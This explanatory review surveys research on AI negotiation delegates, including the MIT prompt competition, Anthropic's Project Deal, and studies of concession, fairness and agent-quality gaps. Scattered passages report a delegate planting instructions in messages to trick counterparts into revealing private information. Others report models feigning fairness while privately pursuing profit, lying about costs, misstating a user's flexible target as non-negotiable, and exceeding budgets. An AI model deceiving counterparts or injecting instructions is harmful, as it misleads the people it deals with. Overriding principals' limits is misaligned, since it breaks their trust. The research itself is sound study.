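How much freedom people have in writing a delegate's instructions probably matters at least as much. Participants in the car experiment decided what to offer first, when to concede and how to argue, and they could refine all of this in simulations. Anthropic's two sets of instructions, by contrast, differed mainly in attitude. The MIT competition also gave participants a great deal of freedom, and they invented tactics that no menu of styles would include. MIT Sloan reports that one of the delegates that captured the most value planted instructions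 in its messages to try to trick its counterparts into revealing private information.

The competition also shows how the average effect of a style can hide large differences between prompts. A delegate called The Art of the Deal had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other delegates routinely walked away from it. Therapist 2.0 was just as determined to capture value but reached deals. If one ruthless prompt drives partners away and another gets excellent prices, ruthlessness may have no effect on average, even though the wording of the prompt matters a great deal to each principal.

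Agents also had less to gain by being tough in Project Swap. A tough car seller can gain another $100 at a time, up to the whole $4,000, while an agent that trades one book for another either gets a better book or doesn't. The score also counted only the agent's own result, so a cooperative agent got no credit for helping someone else leave with a book, even though its instructions asked for that.

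Precise instructions can have large effects, as the patience levels in Liang and Xu's prompts did. Patience directly affects when a delegate should accept an offer, whereas an order to be ruthless leaves the delegate to decide what ruthlessness means in a book swap.

An experiment could combine the two designs to measure how much each factor matters. Each participant would write several sets of instructions, and the researchers would run every set on both weak and strong models. This would show how much of an author's effect is stable across prompts, and whether a stronger model makes up for poor instructions or follows them more exactly. Participants would also need to judge the results themselves, because a delegate that misunderstood its principal can still score well against its own idea of the goal.

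## Built-in conduct: how language-model delegates bargain with one another

A principal who writes "sell my bicycle for the best price you can" leaves the model to pick an opening price, decide how fast to lower it and judge when to walk away. The model makes these choices using habits from its training. Researchers can observe these habits by giving agents the same simple goal and comparing their moves with those of people, other models or an ideal player in game theory. Many models concede easily and nearly always reach a deal, which may reflect a readiness to agree rather than the fairness it can resemble.

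### One trading game for people, models and programs

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had people, language models and purpose-built programs play the same game. Each game had three players and two, three or four colours of chip, and each player began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For each other colour, every player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00, so two players who valued a colour differently could both gain by trading. Players took turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and each made three offers. The other two players accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random to make the trade.

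The 216 human participants each played two games and received real money for what their chips gained in one of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024, then played from the same starting positions, as did "Bayesian" agents, which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent lists the values that other players might place on their chips, removes those that don't fit what the players accept and refuse, and makes the offer with the highest expected gain. No game mixed people with agents or one kind of agent with another.

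Suppose a player values red chips at $0.90 each and wants to trade green chips for five of them. The table shows what three offers are worth to each side.

| Offer for five red chips | Proposer's gain | Responder's gain if a red chip is worth $0.10 to them | Responder's gain if it is worth $0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 green chips | $3.00 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| 5 green chips | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
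| 8 green chips | $0.50 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The Bayesian agents tended to make offers similar to the one in the first row, people to the one in the second, and GPT-4o to the one in the third. Responders are very likely to accept an offer of eight green chips, because even those who value red fairly highly gain from it, but it leaves the proposer with little. The next table shows the averages for the game with three colours.

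| Players | Share of the largest possible total gain | Chips given for each chip received (accepted offers) | Proposer's gain (accepted offers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | 1.04 | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 1.77 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 1.39 | $0.33 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | 0.94 | $3.17 |

Groups of GPT-4o agents gained about as much in total as groups of people, but they traded differently. They offered many chips in return for few, and the other agents usually accepted. People offered roughly one chip for one, and other people refused these offers more often. The Bayesian agents often had their offers refused but still gained the most, partly because each accepted any offer that left it better off. People might well have refused some of those offers as unfair.

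The totals can match because a generous price only moves money from one player to another. In the example, the first responder and the proposer together gain $4.00 whether the price is three green chips or eight. Since everyone takes turns proposing, an agent that gives away most of the gain when it proposes can expect to receive most of it when another agent does. That expectation would fail if one of the three players were a hard bargainer, but Qian and colleagues didn't test mixed groups.

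Easy agreement also had a drawback within the group, because GPT-4o agents often traded away their chips early and then couldn't take a better offer that came later.

It's less clear that the people were being fair. A one-for-one trade is even in chips, but if the responder values red at $0.40, the proposer gains four times as much. Players couldn't see each other's values, so trading equal numbers may have been the only way they could make a trade even. Some did have fairness in mind, since 56 answers in a survey afterwards described a collaborative strategy, although 112 described trying to maximise profit. But equal numbers are also an easy rule of thumb. Two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, swapped exactly one chip for one in about 90% of their offers and created much less surplus than people did.

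### Generosity, agreeableness or bad arithmetic?

The prompt in this game told the models to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money. Yet in the game with two colours, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost an average of about $0.30 on each offer it made that others accepted. A delegate that did this for a real principal would be disobeying instructions.

Some of these concessions may have been mistakes. The game's screen showed people how each offer they were drafting would change the value of their chips, while the models had to calculate this themselves. When a model was answering an offer, the prompt stated how much it would gain or lose. So the models' offers reflect both how willing they were to concede and how well they calculated, and the experiment can't separate the two.

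Qian and colleagues suggest that the models' training on cooperative conversations made them cautious and eager to avoid friction. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes a more specific cause. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the other party believes or prefers. A sycophantic negotiator might concede too early or accept the other side's view of what is reasonable.

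Liang and Xu doubt that training on ratings explains who gains from a deal, because such training should tilt every company's models the same way. In their experiment, however, some companies' models favoured buyers and others favoured sellers. Training on ratings could still make models readier to agree in general, whichever role they favour.

Further training can change how readily a model concedes, which is better evidence that concession comes from training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) studied a small model that often gave in when it met resistance. In one negotiation, it settled for a single book, which was worth nothing to it, when hats and balls were worth five points each. After training on negotiations, the model was more willing to reject bad proposals, and when it conceded, it gave up things worth little to it. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement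 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly trained a Qwen model to buy. Its score for bargaining the price down rose from 0.15 to 0.70 against a seller who begged for a higher price, and from 0.05 to 0.50 against one who insulted it.

### Warmth and dominance in a tournament

Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition that shows how agents' manner affects their results when everyone uses the same model. Entrants wrote one prompt that had to work in any role, and could first practise on the sale of a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts had several terms, so both parties could gain by trading concessions. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, which produced 38,612 negotiations for each of the final's three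 tasks and 180,098 across both rounds.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each prompt began with an order to act as though the model had never learned anything about negotiation, which was meant to make the agents follow their entrants' advice as closely as possible. The competition therefore tests warm and dominant instructions, and doesn't show how warm models are without instructions on how to behave.

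Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and empathy) and on dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score highly on both. One researcher also rated a fifth of the prompts, and their ratings agreed well with the model's.

Between 63% and 75% of negotiations ended in a deal, depending on the task. Deal rates varied widely between agents, from 39% to 87% in the rental negotiations. An agent that failed to reach a deal earned nothing in the price negotiations and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations.

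Warm agents scored higher in the contract negotiations mainly because they avoided impasses. When they made a deal, they earned fewer points than cold agents. They also left a better impression on their counterparts and created more value for both sides, though this last advantage was not statistically significant among negotiations that ended in a deal. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal.

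The 157 people who took part in both rounds made their prompts colder and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results. Designers in earlier trading tournaments made a similar mistake when their revisions lowered the average score. Agents also reached deals less often over the chair (68%) than over the table in the preliminary round (75%), which is consistent with their having become tougher, though the two tasks may have differed in other ways.

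Since entrants chose their own style, the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. Adding warm or cold instructions at random to the same set of prompts would test the effect of warmth more cleanly. Preparation contributed much to the success of NegoMate, the overall winner. MIT Sloan reports that its prompt made the agent work out its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining. Some other agents did well by manipulating their counterparts into revealing private information.

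Warmth may also help less when one side badly needs the deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating no matter how cold the other side is.

### Models against the game-theoretic ideal

Liang and Xu tested newer and stronger models than Vaccaro and colleagues did, on a harder problem. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and included each company's most capable model at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). In the problem, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), though the seller knows that each is equally likely. The two sides have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. A buyer with high demand has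 a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller would then expect less profit to share and ask for less.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can, given what it has learned from the other's offers. If the buyer opens, its first offer reveals the true demand, and the seller accepts that offer. If the seller opens, it makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer will accept, and a low-demand buyer replies with a counteroffer that ends the negotiation in the second round.

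The models took more rounds than theory predicts partly because sellers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, halfway between high and low demand. That offer did little to separate high-demand buyers from low-demand ones, so the two sides had to haggle to find the right quantity. The most capable models took the longest, at 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the least capable. They also reached more efficient contracts, so the extra rounds were useful as long as delay carried no penalty.

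Almost all the negotiations (98.9%) ended in agreement, a far higher share than in the MIT competition. The models and tasks differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the competition does show that models can easily become less willing to agree when people prompt them to push for advantage.

The models used private information partly as theory predicts. Liang and Xu classified the strategies in each negotiation turn by turn. On average, low-demand buyers tried to signal their low demand in 65% of turns, and high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in 14%. The models therefore distinguished, to some extent, between situations where revealing demand helps the buyer and those where hiding it does. But in theory, high-demand buyers should bluff most when they are impatient, and the models bluffed least in that case.

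All nine models also divided the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer was predicted to get about 13% of the surplus but got 40%. When the seller was the impatient one, the buyer was predicted to get about 91% but got 71%.

This pattern could reflect a concern for fairness, but a model that gave too little weight to patience would also produce it. Pairing the model with a counterpart that bargains badly is one way to tell the two explanations apart. A fair-minded model should stop near the middle, while one that only misjudges patience should take as much as it can get.

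### Why an even split can mislead

Two delegates can split a surplus evenly without either of them aiming to. Suppose the bicycle's seller opens at $100 and the buyer at $40, and in every round each delegate gives up a fixed share of the gap between them. If both give up 30%, they meet at $70, and the gap falls below a dollar after five rounds. If both give up 10%, they still meet at $70, but the gap takes 19 rounds to fall below a dollar. If the seller's delegate gives up 30% and the buyer's gives up 10%, the seller makes three quarters of the concessions and the price settles at $55. The seller's delegate follows the same rule in the first and last cases, but its principal gains $30 in the first and $15 in the last.

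The results for Liang and Xu's strongest models show how much the opponent matters. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus for each pairing, including both models that played against themselves and models from different companies that played each other.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43% | 54% | 61% |
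| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Gemini 3 Pro typically opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, and when it bought from Qwen3-Max it ended up with 79%. When it bargained with itself, the average split was close to even because two equally aggressive openings roughly cancelled out, rather than because it aimed for a fair split. GPT-5.2 reasoned more in terms of fair splits, yet when it bargained with itself the buyer got only 38%.

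These figures are also averages over negotiations in which one side or the other was more patient, so 54% can come from some deals that strongly favour the buyer and others that strongly favour the seller.

Qwen3-Max is hard to describe as simply a soft bargainer. As a seller, it kept less than the other two models against every buyer. As a buyer, it got more than they did from every seller. Liang and Xu rank Gemini as the strongest model in mixed pairings, but Gemini's average as a buyer benefits from its negotiations with Qwen's weak sellers. Against the same sellers, Qwen did better. A firm that tested Qwen only as a buyer could be badly surprised when it used the model to sell. (Buyers and sellers had slightly different prompts, so some of the difference between roles may come from the wording.)

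*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) links such results to how fast a model concedes. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining surplus per round, the fastest rate in the comparison, and kept only 24% of the surplus in the deals it made. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 43% per round and kept 73%. Its deal rate of 92% was the lowest of any seller, but it still kept about two thirds of the surplus on average when failed negotiations are counted as zero.

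A delegate that concedes easily may serve both principals well when it bargains with a similar delegate, but serve its own principal poorly against one that concedes less. The size of a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one is a separate question, because the weaker model may also miscalculate or misunderstand the deal.

Polite language is not reliable evidence of fairness. In Liang and Xu's experiment, models sometimes appealed to fairness in their messages while reasoning privately about their own profit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes one negotiation in which a GPT-5.1 agent challenged another's fairness claim, and a second in which an agent lied about its costs.

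### Do newer models still concede?

Qian and colleagues' main comparison and the MIT competition both used models from 2024, so their exact figures are a poor guide to current delegates. Later studies suggest that newer models bargain harder but still rarely walk away. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy goods from simulated suppliers. All 18 beat the score of 0.50 that a model would get by accepting every opening quote, with scores ranging from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7. Only 73 of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. The suppliers almost never walked away either, so a harder line carried little risk of losing the deal.

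Other evidence makes the models look less agreeable. *LLM Rationalis?*, a 2025 comparison of people with four leading models, found that the models anchored at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and adapted little to the situation, whereas people adjusted to their opponents. It also found that better models didn't negotiate better. The extreme anchoring conflicts with the generous offers in the chip game, but a model can open with an extreme demand and then concede quickly. Studies that report only opening offers or only final prices can therefore give different impressions of the same model.

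Some recent models also fail to protect their own side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept money-losing offers when bargaining over a single item, even though it had been told what the item was worth to it. The most capable models in Liang and Xu's study never accepted such a deal when they played against themselves. So even for a capable model, a good record in one kind of negotiation doesn't guarantee the same in another.

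*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models that bargained harder for their own gain were also more deceptive, and that training a model to maximise its own gain increased both tendencies. The trained models' language stayed bland, but they made offers that the other side should have walked away from. A developer who trains an overly generous delegate to concede less would therefore need to check its honesty as well as its prices.

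To learn what a model does when it isn't told to seek profit, researchers need to remove that instruction and change nothing else. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) includes such a comparison, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol acting for a buyer and a seller. The paper studies hold-up, in which one side invests in a deal and the other then renegotiates to capture the gains. When told to maximise profit, the agents still ran into this problem under a contract designed to prevent it.

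Even one model's habits can change with the setting. Pan and colleagues found that delegates that could talk to a user during the negotiation made smaller concessions than delegates bargaining alone, and made more offers (5.0 on average, compared with 2.9). They also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand more often, in 17% of negotiations compared with 3%. One user described a figure as a strong target and said explicitly that it was not a hard minimum, but the delegate told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

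## Unequal delegates: what a stronger model gains and whether the loser notices

When two delegates run on different models, one principal can get a worse deal because the other side's software bargains better. The agent-quality gap is how much a better delegate would improve a principal's result if everything else stayed the same. If the bicycle's buyer would pay $75 through one delegate and $65 through another, with the same instructions and seller, the gap is $10.

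Other differences between buyers also affect the price. A rich buyer may not care about $10, a buyer who knows that the seller needs cash by Friday can hold out for longer, and a practised haggler may write a better prompt. These differences would remain even if everyone used the same model. Outside the laboratory, their effects are hard to separate from the effect of the model, since people with money can also pay for a stronger one. To isolate the model's effect, researchers have to assign models at random or rerun the same negotiation with a different model.

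*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people can get an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Having more agents can make up for lower quality, because a buyer with fifty mediocre delegates can approach fifty sellers at once and take the best offer. The paper also counts an agent's disposition as part of its quality, so a model that is better at programming isn't necessarily a better negotiator.

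### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal randomly assigned AI models to people trading their real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents then listed items, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

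Anthropic ran four such markets at once, with the same people and belongings. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which market was the real one. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items.

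The table shows how much difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

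Users represented by Opus gained about 13% of the $20.05 average price when selling and 12% when buying. The gaps in Anthropic's best-known examples are much larger. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and attracting several bidders, while Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

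The experiment randomly assigned models to people, but it did not randomize which deals took place. Anthropic notes that the price figures may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

The extra deals may have come at other people's expense. If an Opus agent buys a snowboard before a Haiku agent can, the gap between their deal counts grows, but the market has no more deals than if the Haiku agent had bought it. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The two mixed markets had at least as many deals as the two all-Opus ones, unless the second all-Opus market had more than 205.

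A better price for one side comes at the other's expense. If both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would almost cancel, raising the price by only about 23 cents.

### Did aggressive instructions help?

The participants' instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify people who wanted aggressive bargaining, such as one who told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items sold by these people went for roughly $6 more, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which wasn't significant either.

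This doesn't show that aggressive instructions are useless. Opening high is a large part of bargaining aggressively, and adjusting for asking prices removes its effect. Opus, by contrast, got full credit for asking $60 for the ruby when Haiku asked $40. (Some adjustment is still necessary, because aggressive people may simply have owned more valuable things.)

The estimates for instructions are also less precise, because each person had only one bargaining style, whereas Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models. Aggressive sellers' items were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell, close to the 6.6 points for Opus, and neither is statistically significant. The evidence that the model affects prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that instructions don't. But in Project Swap, a later book-trading experiment, Anthropic again found that the model mattered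 more than the instructions.

### Did the losers notice?

The Decoder reported that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic wrote, more cautiously, that they didn't seem to notice. Both claims rest on a survey that 61 of the 69 participants started and 52 finished.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction with their deals 0.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

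An average near 4 can result from opposite complaints cancelling out. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, a Haiku seller who felt cheated might answer 2 and a Haiku buyer who felt cheated might answer 6, for an average of 4.

People can also recognise that one deal is worse than another and still consider both fair. Someone who would have taken $30 for the broken bike might think $38 and $65 were both fair prices, while preferring $65. Perceived fairness can therefore differ from outcome fairness even when people fully understand their results.

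For a more direct test, the survey showed participants what they had bought and sold in all four markets, without revealing the models, and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a third of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 0.345). The test treats each person's choice as a coin toss, so the probability that exactly *k* of the 28 prefer Opus is C(28, *k*)/2²⁸, where C(28, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 28. Adding the probabilities for 17 or more gives 0.172, and doubling this to include equally uneven splits in Haiku's favour gives 0.345.

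A sample of 28 can detect only a strong preference, so that doesn't show that people failed to notice the difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to share the same preference for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows how often repeated surveys of this size would reach that threshold.

| True share of people who prefer their Opus results | Chance of a significant result with 28 people |
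|---|---|
| 60% | About 15% |
| 70% | About 53% |

The observed split is compatible with anywhere from about 42% to 76% of people recognising the stronger model's results as better. At the lower end, people would slightly prefer the weaker model's results. A study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%.

Even fully informed participants wouldn't all have preferred Opus, because they got different goods as well as different prices in each market, and getting the right item may matter more than saving a few dollars. In the real market, one participant's Opus agent bought a snowboard identical to one the participant already owned.

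### What could they compare their deals with?

People need something to compare a price with to notice that it's bad. Participants knew the prices they had named in their interviews, and the survey showed them how their agents had done in the other markets. They didn't know the other side's limit, or that some agents ran on a weaker model. They also answered the survey before any goods or money changed hands, and someone who had already handed over a bike for $38 might have considered the price more carefully.

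Ordinary customers have much less to go on, because they see only one result. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon, 2026) describes a similar problem with grocery prices. Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers to buy the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one supermarket in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59 or $4.79, depending on the shopper, and no shopper could have discovered the differences alone. Instacart described the price differences as limited, randomised tests and later ended them.

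People who use bargaining delegates could pool their prices in the same way. That would work well for new phones or internet contracts, but less well for used bicycles, which differ in condition. A supplier could instead rerun a customer's negotiation with a stronger model and a simulated counterparty, and report the difference, but a supplier that saves money by using a weaker model has little reason to offer this.

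### Simulated sales of phones, cars and houses

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had earlier measured the agent-quality gap in simulated sales. They collected the retail prices of 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and homes) and used 50 of the products in the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above retail price to 20% below wholesale cost. Each of nine models bought from and sold to every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

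OpenAI's o3 was the strongest at getting discounts as a buyer and resisting them as a seller. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini came next, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest. All nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so this ranking is now mainly of historical interest. The ranking also depended on how success was measured. GPT-4.1 earned the highest total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5, while o3 often failed to reach a deal.

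Zhu and colleagues estimated what a weaker model costs its user by taking negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides and replacing one side with GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. The weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more as buyers and received about 7% to 14% less as sellers.

The percentages for sellers' losses measure the fall in the sale price, although the paper presents them as lost profit and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) repeats this. Profit would fall by more. Suppose a car costs a dealer $16,000 and normally sells for $20,000. A 14% lower price of $17,200 would cut the dealer's profit from $4,000 to $1,200, or by 70%. The buyers' 2% loss is also larger than it looks, because 2% of the car's price is $400, a tenth of the $4,000 the two sides are bargaining over.

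These estimates leave out losses from failed negotiations because they use only the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The average price was about $1.4 million, so homes dominate the result, and the percentages may be quite different for phones.

Some models also violated their principals' limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%, while the most reliable model on each measure did so in less than 0.5%. In an example from Stanford HAI, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. Other buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Some agents kept asking for a discount after the seller named a final price, until they ran out of rounds.

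Buyers' agents also won smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty to spend settle too early. If so, telling a delegate how rich its principal is could make it bargain worse. But part of the effect follows from the study's design, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to make any deal within budget.

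### What newer tests found

Liang and Xu's 2026 experiment included the same kind of comparison with newer models. They paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got more in both roles, but on average it helped sellers more. Sellers who switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained 14.4 percentage points against a GPT-5.2 buyer and 6.7 against a GPT-5-mini buyer. Buyers who made the same switch gained 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller and 10.4 against a GPT-5-mini seller. Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered more, but in Project Deal buyers and sellers gained about equally.

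A strong model from another company may not be an upgrade. Qwen3-Max, for example, did poorly as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that greater capability reliably creates more value but doesn't reliably determine who gets it.

The most harmful mistakes may be disappearing faster than stronger models' bargaining advantage. Two older models that don't reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accepted loss-making contracts in 36% and 20% of negotiations. The rate was 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that does reason, and even lower for the newer models. GPT-5-mini users would rarely have accepted a loss-making contract, but they would still have got a smaller share than GPT-5.2 users.

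All these results depend partly on the opponents, because a model looks better when the others are weak. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having 13 models bargain over a price with the same programmed counterparties in the same 1,800 situations, including some where no acceptable deal existed. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they captured, a difference that a firm would miss if it compared only their deal rates.

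The programmed counterparties also let researchers separate skill from information. Zhang and colleagues compared how each model did when it had to infer the other side's situation from the conversation, when it received the best possible estimate, and when it knew the truth. If a model bargains badly even when it knows the truth, the problem is its strategy rather than its ability to read its opponent. However, a model's score against a fixed program doesn't predict whether it would beat another of these models.

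### Would cheap delegates make bargaining more equal?

The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* gives a hopeful forecast. Meta's free Muse app can already negotiate deals and make phone calls for its users, so someone who hates haggling, or doesn't know how, could get help that once required a professional. Sharp and colleagues accept that this could happen but also describe a future in which firms and wealthy people have more and better agents.

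The hopeful forecast assumes that almost everyone can get a competent delegate and that paying more adds little beyond that. The pessimistic one assumes that paying more keeps improving results, and that people with cheap delegates often have to bargain against expensive ones.

They also use different points of comparison. Suppose a confident haggler gains $2,400 when buying a car in person and a timid one gains $1,200. If a free delegate gains each of them $1,800, the $1,200 difference disappears. If the confident buyer then pays for a premium delegate that gains $2,300, there is a new difference of $500, which is smaller but depends on money instead of nerve. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be more troubling than the kinds that already exist.

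This example assumes that the free delegate works equally well for everyone, which is doubtful. When Imas and colleagues had people bargain over a car through the same model, the results varied at least as much as in direct bargaining. Giving everyone the same model removes differences in model quality, but people who write better instructions still do better.

Even if a strong model costs everyone the same, it is worth more to those who make more deals. Suppose it costs $20 a month and gains $2.50 per deal, roughly the price effect in Project Deal. A household would need eight deals a month to break even, while a shop that made a thousand would gain $2,500 for the same $20. Large firms can also run thousands of test negotiations to find out which model sells best for them. A household could still recover the cost of a better model on one large purchase, such as a car.

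The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* warns of a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. The price effects in Project Deal show how one could start. Each side gains by upgrading if the other doesn't, but if both upgrade, the price hardly changes and both pay for the better model. The money isn't entirely wasted if stronger models also find better deals, as they did in Liang and Xu's experiment. There is much less room for that when the two sides are negotiating only the price of a used bike.

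Cheap delegates also can't help customers if shops refuse to deal with them. Manchon describes an ongoing lawsuit in which Amazon is trying to keep out Comet, a browser that can shop for its users, made by the AI company Perplexity. A judge blocked Comet from the store, but an appeals court lifted the order in August 2026, reasoning that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers.

Several proposals try to limit the gap directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions basic delegates for everyone and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Such matching might work between private sellers, but a shop with a strong model has little reason to accept it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Auctions leave less room for persuasion, although richer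 bidders can still outbid the others.

Competition between suppliers could also improve cheap delegates. Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on their quality, which would reward suppliers whose delegates get better deals. But customers can reward quality only if they can recognise it. A seller who is happy with $38 for a broken bike has no reason to look for a delegate that could have sold it for $65.

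## Group outcomes: delegates that share a resource or a market

When several delegates draw on one budget or sell in one market, each can serve its own principal well while the group does badly. They can also cooperate so well that they harm people outside the group. To judge these delegates, researchers have to measure outcomes for everyone affected, including people who have no delegate.

### Paying towards a shared target

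In the collective-risk dilemma, members of a group pay into a common pool over several rounds. If the pool misses a target, they risk losing whatever they have kept. The game is a simple model of problems such as climate policy, where many parties share the cost of avoiding a disaster.

In the usual version, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, and a group that misses it has a 90% chance of losing everything its members have kept. If everyone contributes 2 units a round, the pool reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, an average of 4 units.

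Suppose five players pay 2 units in the first round and the sixth, Farid, pays nothing. The pool now holds 10 units instead of 12. The group needs 110 more from the remaining nine rounds, but payments of 2 from everyone in each round would bring in only 108, so someone has to pay 4 in one round. If another player does, Farid finishes with 22 units, that player with 18 and the rest with 20.

The others may prefer to get even by paying nothing in the second round. If all five do this while Farid pays 2, the pool holds 12 units, half of what it should. Every player would then have to pay 4 units once to catch up, and each may wait for the others to go first.

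A delegate that its principal can't revise during the game could prevent both problems, because the principal can't stop contributing near the end in the hope that others will cover the gap, or retaliate in anger when someone else is stingy. In Schelling's examples, a commitment wins a larger share for the person who makes it. Here it can keep the principal contributing, although a principal could just as easily commit to contributing nothing.

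### Six players and six agents

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea, mostly with university students in Brussels. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters. Three paid a fixed amount each round (0, 2 or 4 units). A "compensator" paid only if the other five group members had paid 10 units or less in the previous round, and a "reciprocator" paid only if they had paid 10 or more. Other participants customised an agent by choosing its first payment, a threshold, and what it should pay when the others' total was above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent once the game began.

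| How the group played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| In person | 8 of 12 (67%) |
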